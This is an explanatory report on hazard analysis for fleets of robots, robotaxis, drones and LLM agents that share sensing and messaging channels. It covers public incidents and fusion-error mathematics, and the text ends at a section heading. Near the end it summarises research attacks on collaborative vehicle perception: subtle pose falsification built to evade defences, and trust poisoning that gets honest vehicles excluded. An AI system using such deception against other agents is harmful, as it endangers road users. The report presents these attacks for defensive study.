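# Hazard analysis of multi-agent AI systems that share perception and signalling channels

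## What is a shared channel, and what does a hazard analysis ask about it?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that works out how a system could do harm, ideally before it does any. Most of its standard methods were developed for machines in which the main concern was a broken part, such as a valve, pump or relay. Systems of several autonomous machines or programs add another concern. If they all perceive the world through one source, or coordinate over one path, a fault there reaches every one of them, even if each is working correctly.

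An agent is a system that observes, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Delivery robots, driverless cars and drones are examples. In an LLM agent, a large language model (the kind of model behind a chatbot) makes the decisions, and it can call tools and exchange messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes agents by their loop of planning a step, acting, observing the result and repeating. It deals with LLM agents but acknowledges that self-driving cars have such a loop too. It calls a system multi-agent when its agents can affect what the others do or know.

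A shared channel is any information source or message path that two or more agents depend on. Some channels carry shared perception, meaning sensing that several agents use. For example, a fleet of vehicles computes its positions from the same satellite signals. In software, servers write their temperatures, loads and error counts to a database called a telemetry store, which several maintenance agents read before deciding what to restart. If the store's readings are an hour old, every agent that reads them works from the same outdated information.

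Other channels are signalling channels, through which agents learn from each other or from a controller what to do or expect. A traffic light is one, and so is a message queue, a list to which some programs add tasks and from which others take them. Some channels are of both kinds, such as a map that also marks closed roads, but the faults differ. A perception fault can put a wall in the wrong place on an agent's map, while a signalling fault gives the agent wrong expectations of its neighbours even if the walls are correct.

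Some channels have no designer. When a car edges forward at a junction, the prediction software in the next car will treat it as about to go, whatever the reason for the movement. Most contact between LLM agents may also be undesigned for now. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found few that connect their agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that start helper agents, yet assistants working for different employees can still affect each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why groups of LLM agents fail, helps in finding such channels by separating what only the agent itself can change, such as its chain of reasoning, from what any agent can change. The second group includes the file system and even an agent's own mailbox, since others write to it. Anything in that group that an agent reads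 before it acts belongs on an analyst's list.

A shared channel can be very unlike a "message". The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, describes a case from the ferries of Washington State. A car rental firm had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferry moved, the rental cars aboard were disabled, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device worked as its makers intended, and all of them responded to the motion of the same ship.

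### An invented warehouse

An invented example makes the methods of hazard analysis easier to follow. Twelve robots carry goods through a warehouse where people also walk in the aisles. A single service, rather than each robot, works out all twelve positions from ceiling camera images. Each robot broadcasts its intended path on one radio channel, and the others listen. A robot may enter an aisle crossing only when a reservation service has granted it a slot. Each robot has one safeguard of its own, a short-range sensor that stops it when something is close in front.

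The warehouse example is realistic. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), known as VDA 5050, is a recommendation from the German car industry's association that lets robots from different makers work under one central controller. The robots and the controller exchange messages over a wireless network through a broker, a program that passes each message to its subscribers. The design allows for failed connections and missing messages. Orders and status reports are sent on a best-effort basis, and a robot that loses its connection to the broker keeps following its order up to the last point the controller has released. According to VDA's announcement, the newest version adds zones where the controller must give explicit authorisation, much like the slots at the invented crossings. It also lets robots share their planned paths with the controller,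 whereas the robots in the warehouse share theirs directly with each other.

The recommendation also states that it is not a safety standard, and it leaves traffic rules, including how to resolve a deadlock, to others. A fleet whose messages all conform to it could therefore still deadlock and block a fire exit.

### Losses, hazards and the chain between them

An analysis of the warehouse starts from what must not happen. A loss is an outcome that the stakeholders will not accept. It is theirs to choose: Leveson and Thomas allow injury and damage, but also a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. For the warehouse the list has two entries, a person struck by a robot and an escape route blocked when people need it. (A real operator would probably add damaged stock.)

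A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Engineers can act on the hazard, but the loss also depends on conditions they may not control. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power station, the hazard is a release of radioactive material and the loss is the deaths downwind. The engineers can do something about the release, but they cannot choose the wind and may have no say over where the nearest town lies. In the warehouse, robots standing across an escape route are a hazard, which leads to a loss only if a fire alarm also goes off.

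Newcomers tend to list "camera failure" as a hazard, and the handbook warns against this. A camera failure is one possible cause of a hazard. The hazard itself should describe the whole system and name no component, because once the list says "camera", the analysts stop looking for other ways a robot could end up too close to a person. The list should also be fairly short. As a rule of thumb, the handbook suggests grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, needed only two losses and four hazards for a real gravel quarry where driverless haulers share the ground with a human-driven wheel loader and excavator. Each hauler depends heavily on the wireless network and on correct commands from a single fleet control system. One of the four hazards is that a hauler does not keep a safe distance from people.

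The warehouse list, with labels:

| Label | Description | Can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Loss: a robot strikes a person | |
| L2 | Loss: robots block an escape route when people need it | |
| H1 | Hazard: a moving robot does not keep the set distance from a person | L1 |
| H2 | Hazard: two robots are in one crossing at the same time | L1, L2 |
| H3 | Hazard: robots stand still across an escape route | L2 |
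| C1 | Shared perception: the ceiling-camera service, which gives all positions | H1, H2, H3 if faulty |
| C2 | Signalling channel: the radio channel, which carries intended paths | H1, H3 if faulty |
| C3 | Signalling channel: the reservation service, which grants slots at crossings | H2, H3 if faulty |

The table lists only designed channels, but the robots' movement is also a channel. When a robot halts, the robot behind it senses an obstacle, and a person who sees a robot slow down may take that as permission to cross.

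One example illustrates the remaining terms. A screw in a ceiling bracket works loose, which is the cause. The camera tilts, and the service reports positions that are 40 centimetres off. This is the failure mode, the specific way in which a component, message or interaction goes wrong. A robot then drives 40 centimetres closer to the side of the aisle where people walk, which is hazard H1. Someone steps out from between the shelves and the robot hits them, which is loss L1. Everything that follows from the failure mode is a consequence of it, and the loss is the consequence that the operator cares about. The labels depend somewhat on who is doing the analysis. For the firm that services the brackets, the loose screw is a failure mode with its own cause.

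The terms "risk" and "risk factor" are easy to confuse. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) define a risk as a failure mode together with its probability and the severity of its consequences. Their 2026 framework defines a risk factor as a condition that makes failure more likely but is not itself a failure. For example, running twelve robots on a single camera service is a risk factor, even if nothing has gone wrong yet and perhaps nothing will.

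### Forward from a fault, backward from a loss

An analyst can trace such a chain in either direction. In forward analysis, the analyst supposes that one thing has gone wrong in one particular way and works out the consequences. The best-known form is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which covers a system part by part.

If the camera service delivers positions half a second late, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second is 75 centimetres further along than it computes. If it has no slot at the next crossing and has to wait at the line, it brakes half a second late and stops with its front 75 centimetres into the crossing, where another robot may hold a valid slot, which is H2. The stop sensors may still prevent a collision, but then both robots stand in the crossing, and if an escape route runs through it, the result is H3. The same error is harmless when a robot leaves a crossing,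 because it gives back its slot a moment after it has left and the next robot only waits a little longer. The delay affects all twelve robots, so these hazards can occur at every crossing on the same afternoon.

In backward analysis, the analyst starts with a loss and works out what would have to be true for it to occur, then does the same for each answer. Fault tree analysis, the classic form, lays out the answers as a tree of ANDs and ORs. For L2, the blocked escape route, to occur, robots must be standing in the route. They might have lost track of their positions and stopped where they were, or two of them might each be waiting for the other to clear a crossing. After an alarm, the stop sensors might also have halted every robot in the way of people hurrying down the aisle towards the exit.

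In that last branch, the sensors work correctly and people follow the signs. Nothing is broken, so a forward search through a list of faults would never have started there. The branch also shows a conflict between losses that is easy to miss when considering them one at a time. For most channel faults, the obvious fallback (what an agent does once it has lost a channel or no longer trusts it) is to stand still, which works well against L1 but badly against L2.

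Backward analysis finds causes only for the losses that someone has listed. Forward analysis can reveal effects that nobody anticipated, but it usually considers one fault at a time, so it tends to miss harm that requires two faults together, such as a wrong position and a blind stop sensor. Twelve sensors of one make do not provide twelve separate safeguards if the same dust can blind them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Analysts generally work in both directions and check whether the results agree.

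### Why testing each agent alone answers neither question

A manufacturer could test one of these robots alone for a year without learning how a late position affects twelve of them, or how the escape route comes to be blocked. Leveson and Thomas give four conditions for studying the parts of a system separately and adding up the results. The parts must operate independently, and they must behave the same alone as they do in the whole system. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and it must be enough to examine interactions two at a time. The warehouse breaks the first condition by design, because each robot's behaviour depends on what the others broadcast and reserve. It breaks the third when one robot reroutes around another and the second reroutes in response.

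Software agents can also interfere with each other through a shared file. In the main example of Yang and colleagues, one coding agent reads a file and starts writing a program that calls a function in it by name. Before it finishes, a second agent tidies the file and renames the function. Each agent has done its task correctly and would have passed a test on its own, but the program no longer runs.

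Reid and colleagues (2025) wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, using a family of numbered senders and a family of numbered receivers. Sender 3 sends the number 3 to its partner and stops. Receiver 3 runs a forbidden program if it receives the number 3 and otherwise does nothing. Each is harmless alone, because the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a message. Sender 3 is also harmless when paired with receiver 5, but when it is paired with receiver 3, the forbidden program runs.

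It follows that no list of approved agents can separate safe pairs from unsafe ones. Sender 3 and receiver 5 are a safe pair, so both must be on the list. Sender 5 and receiver 3 must be on it for the same reason. But the list then also allows sender 3 with receiver 3, which is an unsafe pair. An authority could ban every receiver of this sort, which would be safe but would also exclude many harmless pairs.

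*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reaches a similar result by looking at agents' capabilities. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it by combining their capabilities. For example, one may be able to read the personnel files and the other to send mail outside the company. The smallest case involves three capabilities, where two together unlock the third. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs cannot show this.

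These are toy constructions, and a fair objection to the first is that a tester who fed receiver 3 every possible number would soon find the trigger. Agents should therefore be tested on simulated messages before they receive real ones. But the tester then has to know what can arrive over the channel, in what order and how late, which depends on the rest of the system. In the warehouse, the rest of the system includes the eleven other robots and any model the operator buys next year.

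Testing the whole system at once avoids the problem in principle. Franco and Gershenson show that if every agent has bounded memory and every tool it calls always returns an answer, running the group for long enough will settle whether it is safe, because it has only finitely many joint states. But if each agent can be in N states, n agents can have up to Nⁿ joint states, so twelve robots with ten states each could have a trillion. No test programme covers all the states of a real fleet, so somebody has to choose which ones to examine, and a list of losses and shared channels is a reasonable place to start.

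## What has happened when deployed fleets lost or misread a shared channel?

Real incidents show which channels have failed in practice and what the agents did next, so an analyst can use them to check a list of channels. The public record is thin because operators hold most of the data and tend to release it only when a regulator asks. It therefore matters who established each step in the account of an incident.

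### San Francisco: dark signals and a backlog of requests

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars on those streets. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

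According to Waymo, its cars could handle dark traffic lights, but an extra precaution held some of them up. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. At some dark signals, the car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. The answer usually comes promptly, but that evening requests arrived faster than the staff could handle them, and some cars stood waiting in the intersections. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step early in its deployment, and it had worked during smaller outages.

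If Waymo is right, the fault passed through two shared channels. The power cut turned off the traffic lights, and the cars' common rule for dark signals then led them to request help from the same help desk. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That may be enough when cars need help independently, but far too few when one cause makes them all need it at once.

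California's utilities regulator put written questions to the company, and Waymo (2026) answered with figures and times. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments as well. Together the two filings give this timeline:

| Time on 20 December | Event | Reported by |
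|---|---|---|
| About 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual volume | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
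| 5:32 p.m. | Fire crews set out for a working fire; a Waymo car blocks one of the units | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |

The backlog cannot explain every blockage, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged. Suspending the service did not clear the streets either, since stopping new bookings does not move a car that is already stuck in an intersection.

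Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the regulator defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch the car. Waymo cautioned that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some were caused by congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, and the company cannot always tell afterwards whether a car needed the help it got.

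The filing gives 1,593 stops by at most 829 cars, so some cars must have stopped more than once. KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, have since misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo knew of two instances in which firefighters or other first responders had to move a car themselves, while the city's records show at least four.

SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six during all of the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stalled Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. The agency considers these numbers a serious undercount because its staff were busy keeping the service running and did not record everything. It also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, which left human drivers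 in gridlock too. The delayed ambulance and the two obstructed fire responses are better evidence of the cars' effects, because dispatch records link each to a particular car.

The blocked ambulance is the street version of hazard H3 in the warehouse example, robots standing still across an escape route. A stationary car is fairly safe for its passenger, and one stationary car is a nuisance that others can drive around. A fleet that follows the same waiting rule can close several routes on the same evening, when emergency crews have more calls than usual. (The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, against a daily average of 507.)

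Emergency services had a separate telephone line for getting a Waymo car moved. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in remote assistance requests at a city hearing in March 2026. A hazard analysis that counted the telephone line as an independent backup for the help desk would therefore have been wrong. Dispatchers had already failed to get an effective response from the line during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls. A state law requires operators, by 1 July 2026, to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

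Another possible explanation is that the blackout also took down the mobile network, so the cars could not reach the help desk. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, offered this as speculation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Neither Waymo, in its two accounts, nor the city, in its filing, mentions a loss of mobile coverage, and Waymo blames only the volume of requests. The difference matters for prevention because more staff would shorten a queue but would not restore a lost connection. Smith also suggested that poor sorting of the requests could have added to the delays caused by the staff shortage. In the images he saw, some robotaxis were blocking others. If remote workers treat each car separately, they may clear one to move while the car blocking it is still waiting for help.

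Nobody outside Waymo can yet check which of these mechanisms caused the most disruption. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The city also lacks the location and duration of each stop, because Waymo claims that the detailed data is confidential.

Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and should reduce requests. That seems sensible, but the mark is a new shared channel. It could arrive late or cover the wrong streets, so the hazard analysis has to include it.

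### Wuhan: a hundred stopped cars and no published cause

The effects of the Wuhan outage are well documented, but the events that led to it mostly are not. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. Police blamed a "system failure", reported no injuries and said they were still investigating the cause, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, while the reported police statement mentioned only numerous cars. The doors opened, but some passengers were unwilling to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. There may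 also have been collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

The hundred cars almost certainly stopped for a common reason, since they belonged to one fleet and broke down in one city on one evening, but that reason is much less clear. Many accounts blame a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, but the evidence is weak. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats a Chinese newspaper's account of a passenger who recalled that his car's screen showed a fault in the driving system, and that a customer service worker then told him by phone that it was a network fault. The worker may have been repeating a standard answer. TechNode (2026) cited unnamed analysts who thought that either cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms might have triggered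 a "safe stop", a programmed halt for when the software detects a problem. By August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news portal, was stating as fact that a "cloud system failure" had caused the stoppage, without naming a source.

These possibilities differ for a hazard analyst. If the link failed, the analyst would ask why the cars could not pull over without it. If the cloud service stayed connected but sent bad data, the cars would need a way to detect that, and a second mobile network would not help. A faulty software update could also have stopped all the cars while every channel was working. The Wuhan incident would then be a common-cause failure, but not one caused by a lost channel.

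Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters on 2 April that it would publish the findings of its investigation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not commented on the cause as of 5 September.

The passengers' accounts suggest that the help line may have had trouble too. The man with the network fault reached customer service within seconds by pressing the SOS button on the car's ceiling. Another passenger said he pressed his emergency button several times and was cut off each time. He had to call customer service more than 20 times to get through, and the rescue staff took a long time to arrive. Two accounts are too few to establish that the line was overloaded, but after San Francisco, overload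 would be the first thing to check.

The outage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, in The Straits Times, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who told Bloomberg that regulators had suspended new permits for driverless vehicles across China. Operators could not add robotaxis, begin new test projects or expand to another city. Reuters could not immediately confirm Bloomberg's report, according to *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, in The Standard. Bloomberg's sources later said that an industry-wide safety review had ended in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. By early August, people could again book Apollo Go cars in three outlying districts of Wuhan.

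### Orlando: one show file for 500 drones

On 21 December 2024, the operator Sky Elements launched 500 small drones, each weighing about a kilogram, over Lake Eola in Orlando. Several collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The drones were the agents, and their shared channel was the data that told them where to fly. They followed a script, so they had much less to decide than a driverless taxi. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* sets out the sequence of events.

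Shortly before the show, about five drones failed to accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the start. They then rebooted the whole fleet, and every drone showed green except two, which the crew removed. At lift-off the drones did not rise in even layers, and as they moved to their first formation they changed position and height and collided. The crew later found that the file with the final flight paths had never been sent.

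The whole show was also rotated by 7°, according to the operator, which cited aircraft logs. A rotation of that size moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. It would not by itself make drones collide, because the distances between them stay the same when they all turn about the same centre. The missing file is the more likely reason for the collisions, although the NTSB had not determined a cause at that stage. The rotation did bring the show's geofence, the programmed boundary meant to keep the drones inside a safe area, too close to the audience. The crew had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, and the two errors together shrank the safety area.

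In Orlando, the geofence turned with the show, so it was not an independent safeguard against wrong flight paths. Any check that takes its position from the same source as the thing it checks has this weakness, and counting the safeguards on a diagram does not reveal it. The status display had a similar gap, since it could evidently show green whether or not the final flight paths had arrived.

The account is still incomplete. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, took the report to mean that several drones had not received their flight data. The NTSB wrote only that the file "had not been sent" and did not state how many drones lacked it. Most of the fleet finished the show and landed normally. Much of the evidence comes from the operator, since the NTSB did not travel to the scene, although it did obtain memory cards from about 42 of the affected drones.

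The pilot could have paused the show after the first collisions, but he judged it safer for the audience to let the remaining drones continue, because so many were in the air and pausing them took so many steps. Halting is the usual fallback on the ground, but here it would have carried its own risk.

### San Francisco again: parked cars that honked at each other

A much less serious case shows how a channel can arise without anyone designing it. In the summer of 2024, Waymo's cars began waiting and recharging between rides in a San Francisco parking lot. Neighbours soon heard honking at all hours. One told the Los Angeles Times that he had found it funny at first (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024).

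Waymo explained the cause of the honking in ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024). The cars' software for preventing low-speed crashes sounded the horn when, for instance, another vehicle reversed too close. This makes sense on a street, where the other vehicle usually has a driver who can hear. In the lot, the other vehicle was generally another empty Waymo car manoeuvring into or out of a space. The cars set off each other's horns as they moved, and the only people who heard them were nearby residents in bed.

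Based on this explanation, the cars appear to have been reacting to each other's movements. It is not known whether one car's horn ever set off another's, although the phrase "honking at each other" suggests it. A test of a single car among human drivers would have found the feature working well, and the nuisance appeared only when many of these cars shared a small space. The honking had begun on 28 July, and according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, at least two software updates had failed to end it.

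### How far these incidents can be generalised

The reported causes are things the machines shared, such as a waiting rule, a help desk or a show file, though the shared element in Wuhan is still unknown. No public account traces the trouble to a single defective vehicle. In San Francisco and Orlando, a safeguard was also tied to the problem it was meant to guard against. That is a reason to check what every fallback and backup shares with the main system, but it doesn't show that most fleet failures happen this way. These incidents became public because they blocked streets, injured a child or kept a neighbourhood awake. When a robot fleet jams inside a private warehouse, the public isn't affected and the operator has little reason to tell anyone.

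The cases are even weaker evidence of how often such events occur. Calculating a rate requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which a failure could have happened. Companies often report the distance driven, and Baidu reports more than 240 million kilometres without anyone at the wheel. Distance is the wrong measure for shared channels because a power cut affects every car in the area, however far each has driven. The useful measure would be the number of blackouts, network failures and corrupted data files the fleets have been through, including those that caused no trouble. Waymo said its cars had handled smaller outages well but did not say how many there were.

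Past damage is also a poor guide to future damage. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area of San Francisco that December evening. The city told the regulator that it worried more about a much larger fleet, or a much larger emergency such as an earthquake, when stalled cars could block evacuation routes, than about what happened that evening.

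## How do shared sensing and messages produce errors that no single agent would make?

Public accounts of incidents rarely include the messages the machines exchanged, so the detailed mechanisms are better known from mathematics and experiments. In most of these mechanisms, each agent handles its information sensibly, but the information is older or less independent than the agent's software assumes.

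### Counting the same measurement twice

Two robots, A and B, each estimate the position of a pallet in an aisle with a variance of 1 square metre. (Variance is the average squared error, so its square root, here 1 metre, is the typical size of an error.) The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking positions, combines independent estimates by adding their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. When A sends its estimate to B, B adds the two precisions of 1 to get 2, which gives a variance of 0.5. This is correct because B now has two measurements.

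Then B sends its result back. A adds B's precision of 2 to its own precision of 1, gets 3, and computes a variance of 0.33. Neither agent has taken a new measurement, but A has now counted its own measurement twice because B's estimate already included it.

If the robots continue, the computed variance falls towards zero. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, works through this loop for a harsher case, in which both robots start with copies of a single estimate. The computed values are the same in both cases, because the rule takes no account of where an estimate came from:

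| Message | Variance the receiver computes | Actual variance, two independent measurements | Actual variance, two copies of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A to B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2, B to A | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 3, A to B | 0.20 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 4, B to A | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 5, A to B | 0.08 | 0.53 | 1 |

Even with two independent measurements, the robots end up with slightly less accurate estimates than B had after the first message, because the loop gives too much weight to A's measurement. The larger problem is false confidence. After five messages, B assumes a typical error of 28 centimetres, but the actual figure is 73. If B keeps a clearance of three times the typical error around the pallet, it leaves 83 centimetres instead of 2.2 metres.

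An overconfident robot also gives too little weight to new measurements. Suppose B takes a new measurement with a variance of 1. Given its real uncertainty, B should give the measurement about 35% of the weight, but the Kalman rule uses B's understated variance and gives it 7%. If someone has moved the pallet, B will take a long time to correct its estimate.

With twelve robots, A's measurement may return to A through several others. Some correlations arise without any such loop. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which describes drones that track objects at sea, lists shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations, common models of how targets move, and relayed information as sources of correlation. In the warehouse, all twelve positions come from the ceiling cameras, so the robots' errors are correlated before they exchange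 any messages. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails when agents pool their sensing.

If the robots keep a record of the information they have in common, they can subtract it when they combine their estimates. A has a precision of 1, B has 2, and the measurement they share accounts for 1, so the correct combined precision is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, which again gives a variance of 0.5. According to *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023), tracking the common data can be cumbersome in large networks, and the alternative may be to restrict how the agents are connected.

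Covariance intersection is a remedy that needs no such records. It combines two estimates x₁ and x₂, with variances P₁ and P₂, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P · (w·x₁/P₁ + (1 − w)·x₂/P₂)

For positions in two or three dimensions, P₁ and P₂ are covariance matrices and 1/P is a matrix inverse. The two weights add up to 1, so the method never counts the pair as more than one estimate's worth of information. If both variances are 1, the combined variance is 1 for any w, however often A and B exchange messages. Li shows that if neither input understates its actual error, the result doesn't either, whatever the correlation between them.

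Covariance intersection loses precision when the measurements are independent. After the first message, B had two independent measurements, which justified a variance of 0.5. Covariance intersection gives 1, so B's safety margin is 41% wider than necessary. For a single number, the method can never improve on the better of the two inputs. It does help when the robots see the pallet from different sides. If A's variance is 1 along the aisle and 4 across it, and B's is the reverse, equal weights give a variance of 1.6 in both directions, compared with the 0.8 that independent errors would justify.

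Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound than covariance intersection for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. For three or more, covariance intersection is not necessarily the best method. With two, an engineer has to find out something about the correlation to recover the lost precision. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) notes that such cautious estimates may reduce accuracy and slow the convergence of a running estimator.

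*Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (2026), which merges robots' maps this way, points out another drawback of the method. Because it applies a single weight to a whole map, it discounts a sender's information even about places that only the sender has observed. With equal weights, the variance there roughly doubles, although no information about those places could have been counted twice.

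Li presents a compromise that splits each variance into a part that may be correlated and a part known to be independent, and treats only the first part cautiously. If each robot's variance is 1 and half of it is independent, the combined variance is 0.75. An analyst should ask who decided on the split, because the guarantee fails if the "independent" half comes from the same cameras. None of these methods detects a source that is wrong. If a tilted ceiling camera shifts every position by 40 centimetres while reporting a variance of a few square centimetres, the inputs understate the error, and so will the result.

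### Old messages and misaligned headings

A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.6 metres in 300 milliseconds. If another robot treats a position message that is 300 milliseconds old as current, it places the sender 0.6 metres behind its true position. For a car at 50 kilometres an hour, the error is 4.2 metres, about the length of the car.

With a timestamp, the receiver can project the position forward, which works well as long as the sender keeps its speed and direction. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared just after sending, the projection is only 9 centimetres off. If it turns sharply into a side aisle, the receiver expects it 0.6 metres ahead when it is 0.6 metres to the side, an error of 0.85 metres, which is larger than if the receiver had made no correction. Timestamps also require the robots' clocks to agree. A clock that is 200 milliseconds out adds a constant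 error of 0.4 metres at this speed, and neither robot can detect it from the message alone. The time signal is therefore also a shared channel, though a hazard analysis can easily omit it.

An error in a vehicle's heading can also go unnoticed until another vehicle uses its reports. When a vehicle reports a pedestrian "50 metres straight ahead", the receiver has to convert this to its own coordinates using the sender's position and heading. If the heading is wrong by 1 degree, the receiver places the pedestrian 0.87 metres from where they really stand (50 × tan 1°). At 10 metres, the same heading error shifts the pedestrian's position by only 17 centimetres. The sender has no reason to notice the error, because the pedestrian is straight ahead of it whatever its heading on the map, and it will brake in time.

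The receiver may have detected the same pedestrian itself, and must decide whether the two detections are one person or two. Engineers call this data association, and often handle it by setting a gate, a maximum distance within which two detections count as the same object. If each detection has a typical error of 20 centimetres, a gate set at three times the typical error of the difference between them is 0.85 metres. The displaced report lies 0.87 metres away, just outside the gate, so the receiver maps two pedestrians where there is only one. A wider gate would have merged the detections correctly, but it would also merge two real people walking side by side.

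Double counting makes this worse because it shrinks the computed errors, which in turn shrinks the gate, so smaller misalignments are enough to create a phantom.

### False and missing objects in shared perception

In collaborative perception, some vehicles share their position along with raw sensor readings, intermediate neural network results, or lists of detected objects, and combine this data into one picture. A car can then detect a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, but it can also act on an object that none of its own sensors could confirm.

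*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes how a dishonest vehicle could mislead another through the perception data it shares. According to the paper, some existing defences look for large discrepancies, such as an object that one vehicle has inserted or removed. Its attack, PosePert, instead slightly changes the reported position and orientation of objects, and the paper presents it as able to evade existing defences. The attack is tailored to the traffic scenario because a small shift matters only in the right place. For example, reporting a parked car half a metre closer to the lane than it is could make the victim brake or swerve, while reporting a cyclist half a metre further from the lane could make the victim pass too close.

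Such an attack is hard to catch, probably because an honest vehicle with a 1-degree heading error misplaces distant objects by more than half a metre. A defence that raised an alarm at every half-metre disagreement would therefore go off constantly. The defence proposed in the paper checks the objects that influence the victim's driving, rather than monitoring all the shared data equally. That should make it more sensitive to attacks that affect driving, although small attacks and honest errors will still look alike to some extent.

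A defence against false data can also cause errors. Several systems exclude a vehicle whose data conflict with what most others report, on the assumption that honest vehicles agree. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this assumption without tampering with any messages. The attack uses a physical object designed to look different from different viewpoints. When one honest vehicle fails to detect the object and the others detect it, the defence wrongly classifies that vehicle as dishonest and discards its data.

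Suppose that four cars share what they detect as they approach a junction, and only the fourth can see a child behind a parked van. If the fourth car misses a strange object that the other three report, a defence based on majority voting discards everything the fourth car reported, including the child. The fourth car still sees the child, but the other three lose the warning.

Both studies concern deliberate attacks. They are evidence of what is possible, but they don't establish how often honest vehicles would mislead each other in ordinary traffic. The second mechanism doesn't strictly require an attacker, though. A mirror-glass front or a half-hidden lorry can also look different from two sides, and majority voting would treat that disagreement the same way.

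### One help desk and 800 vehicles

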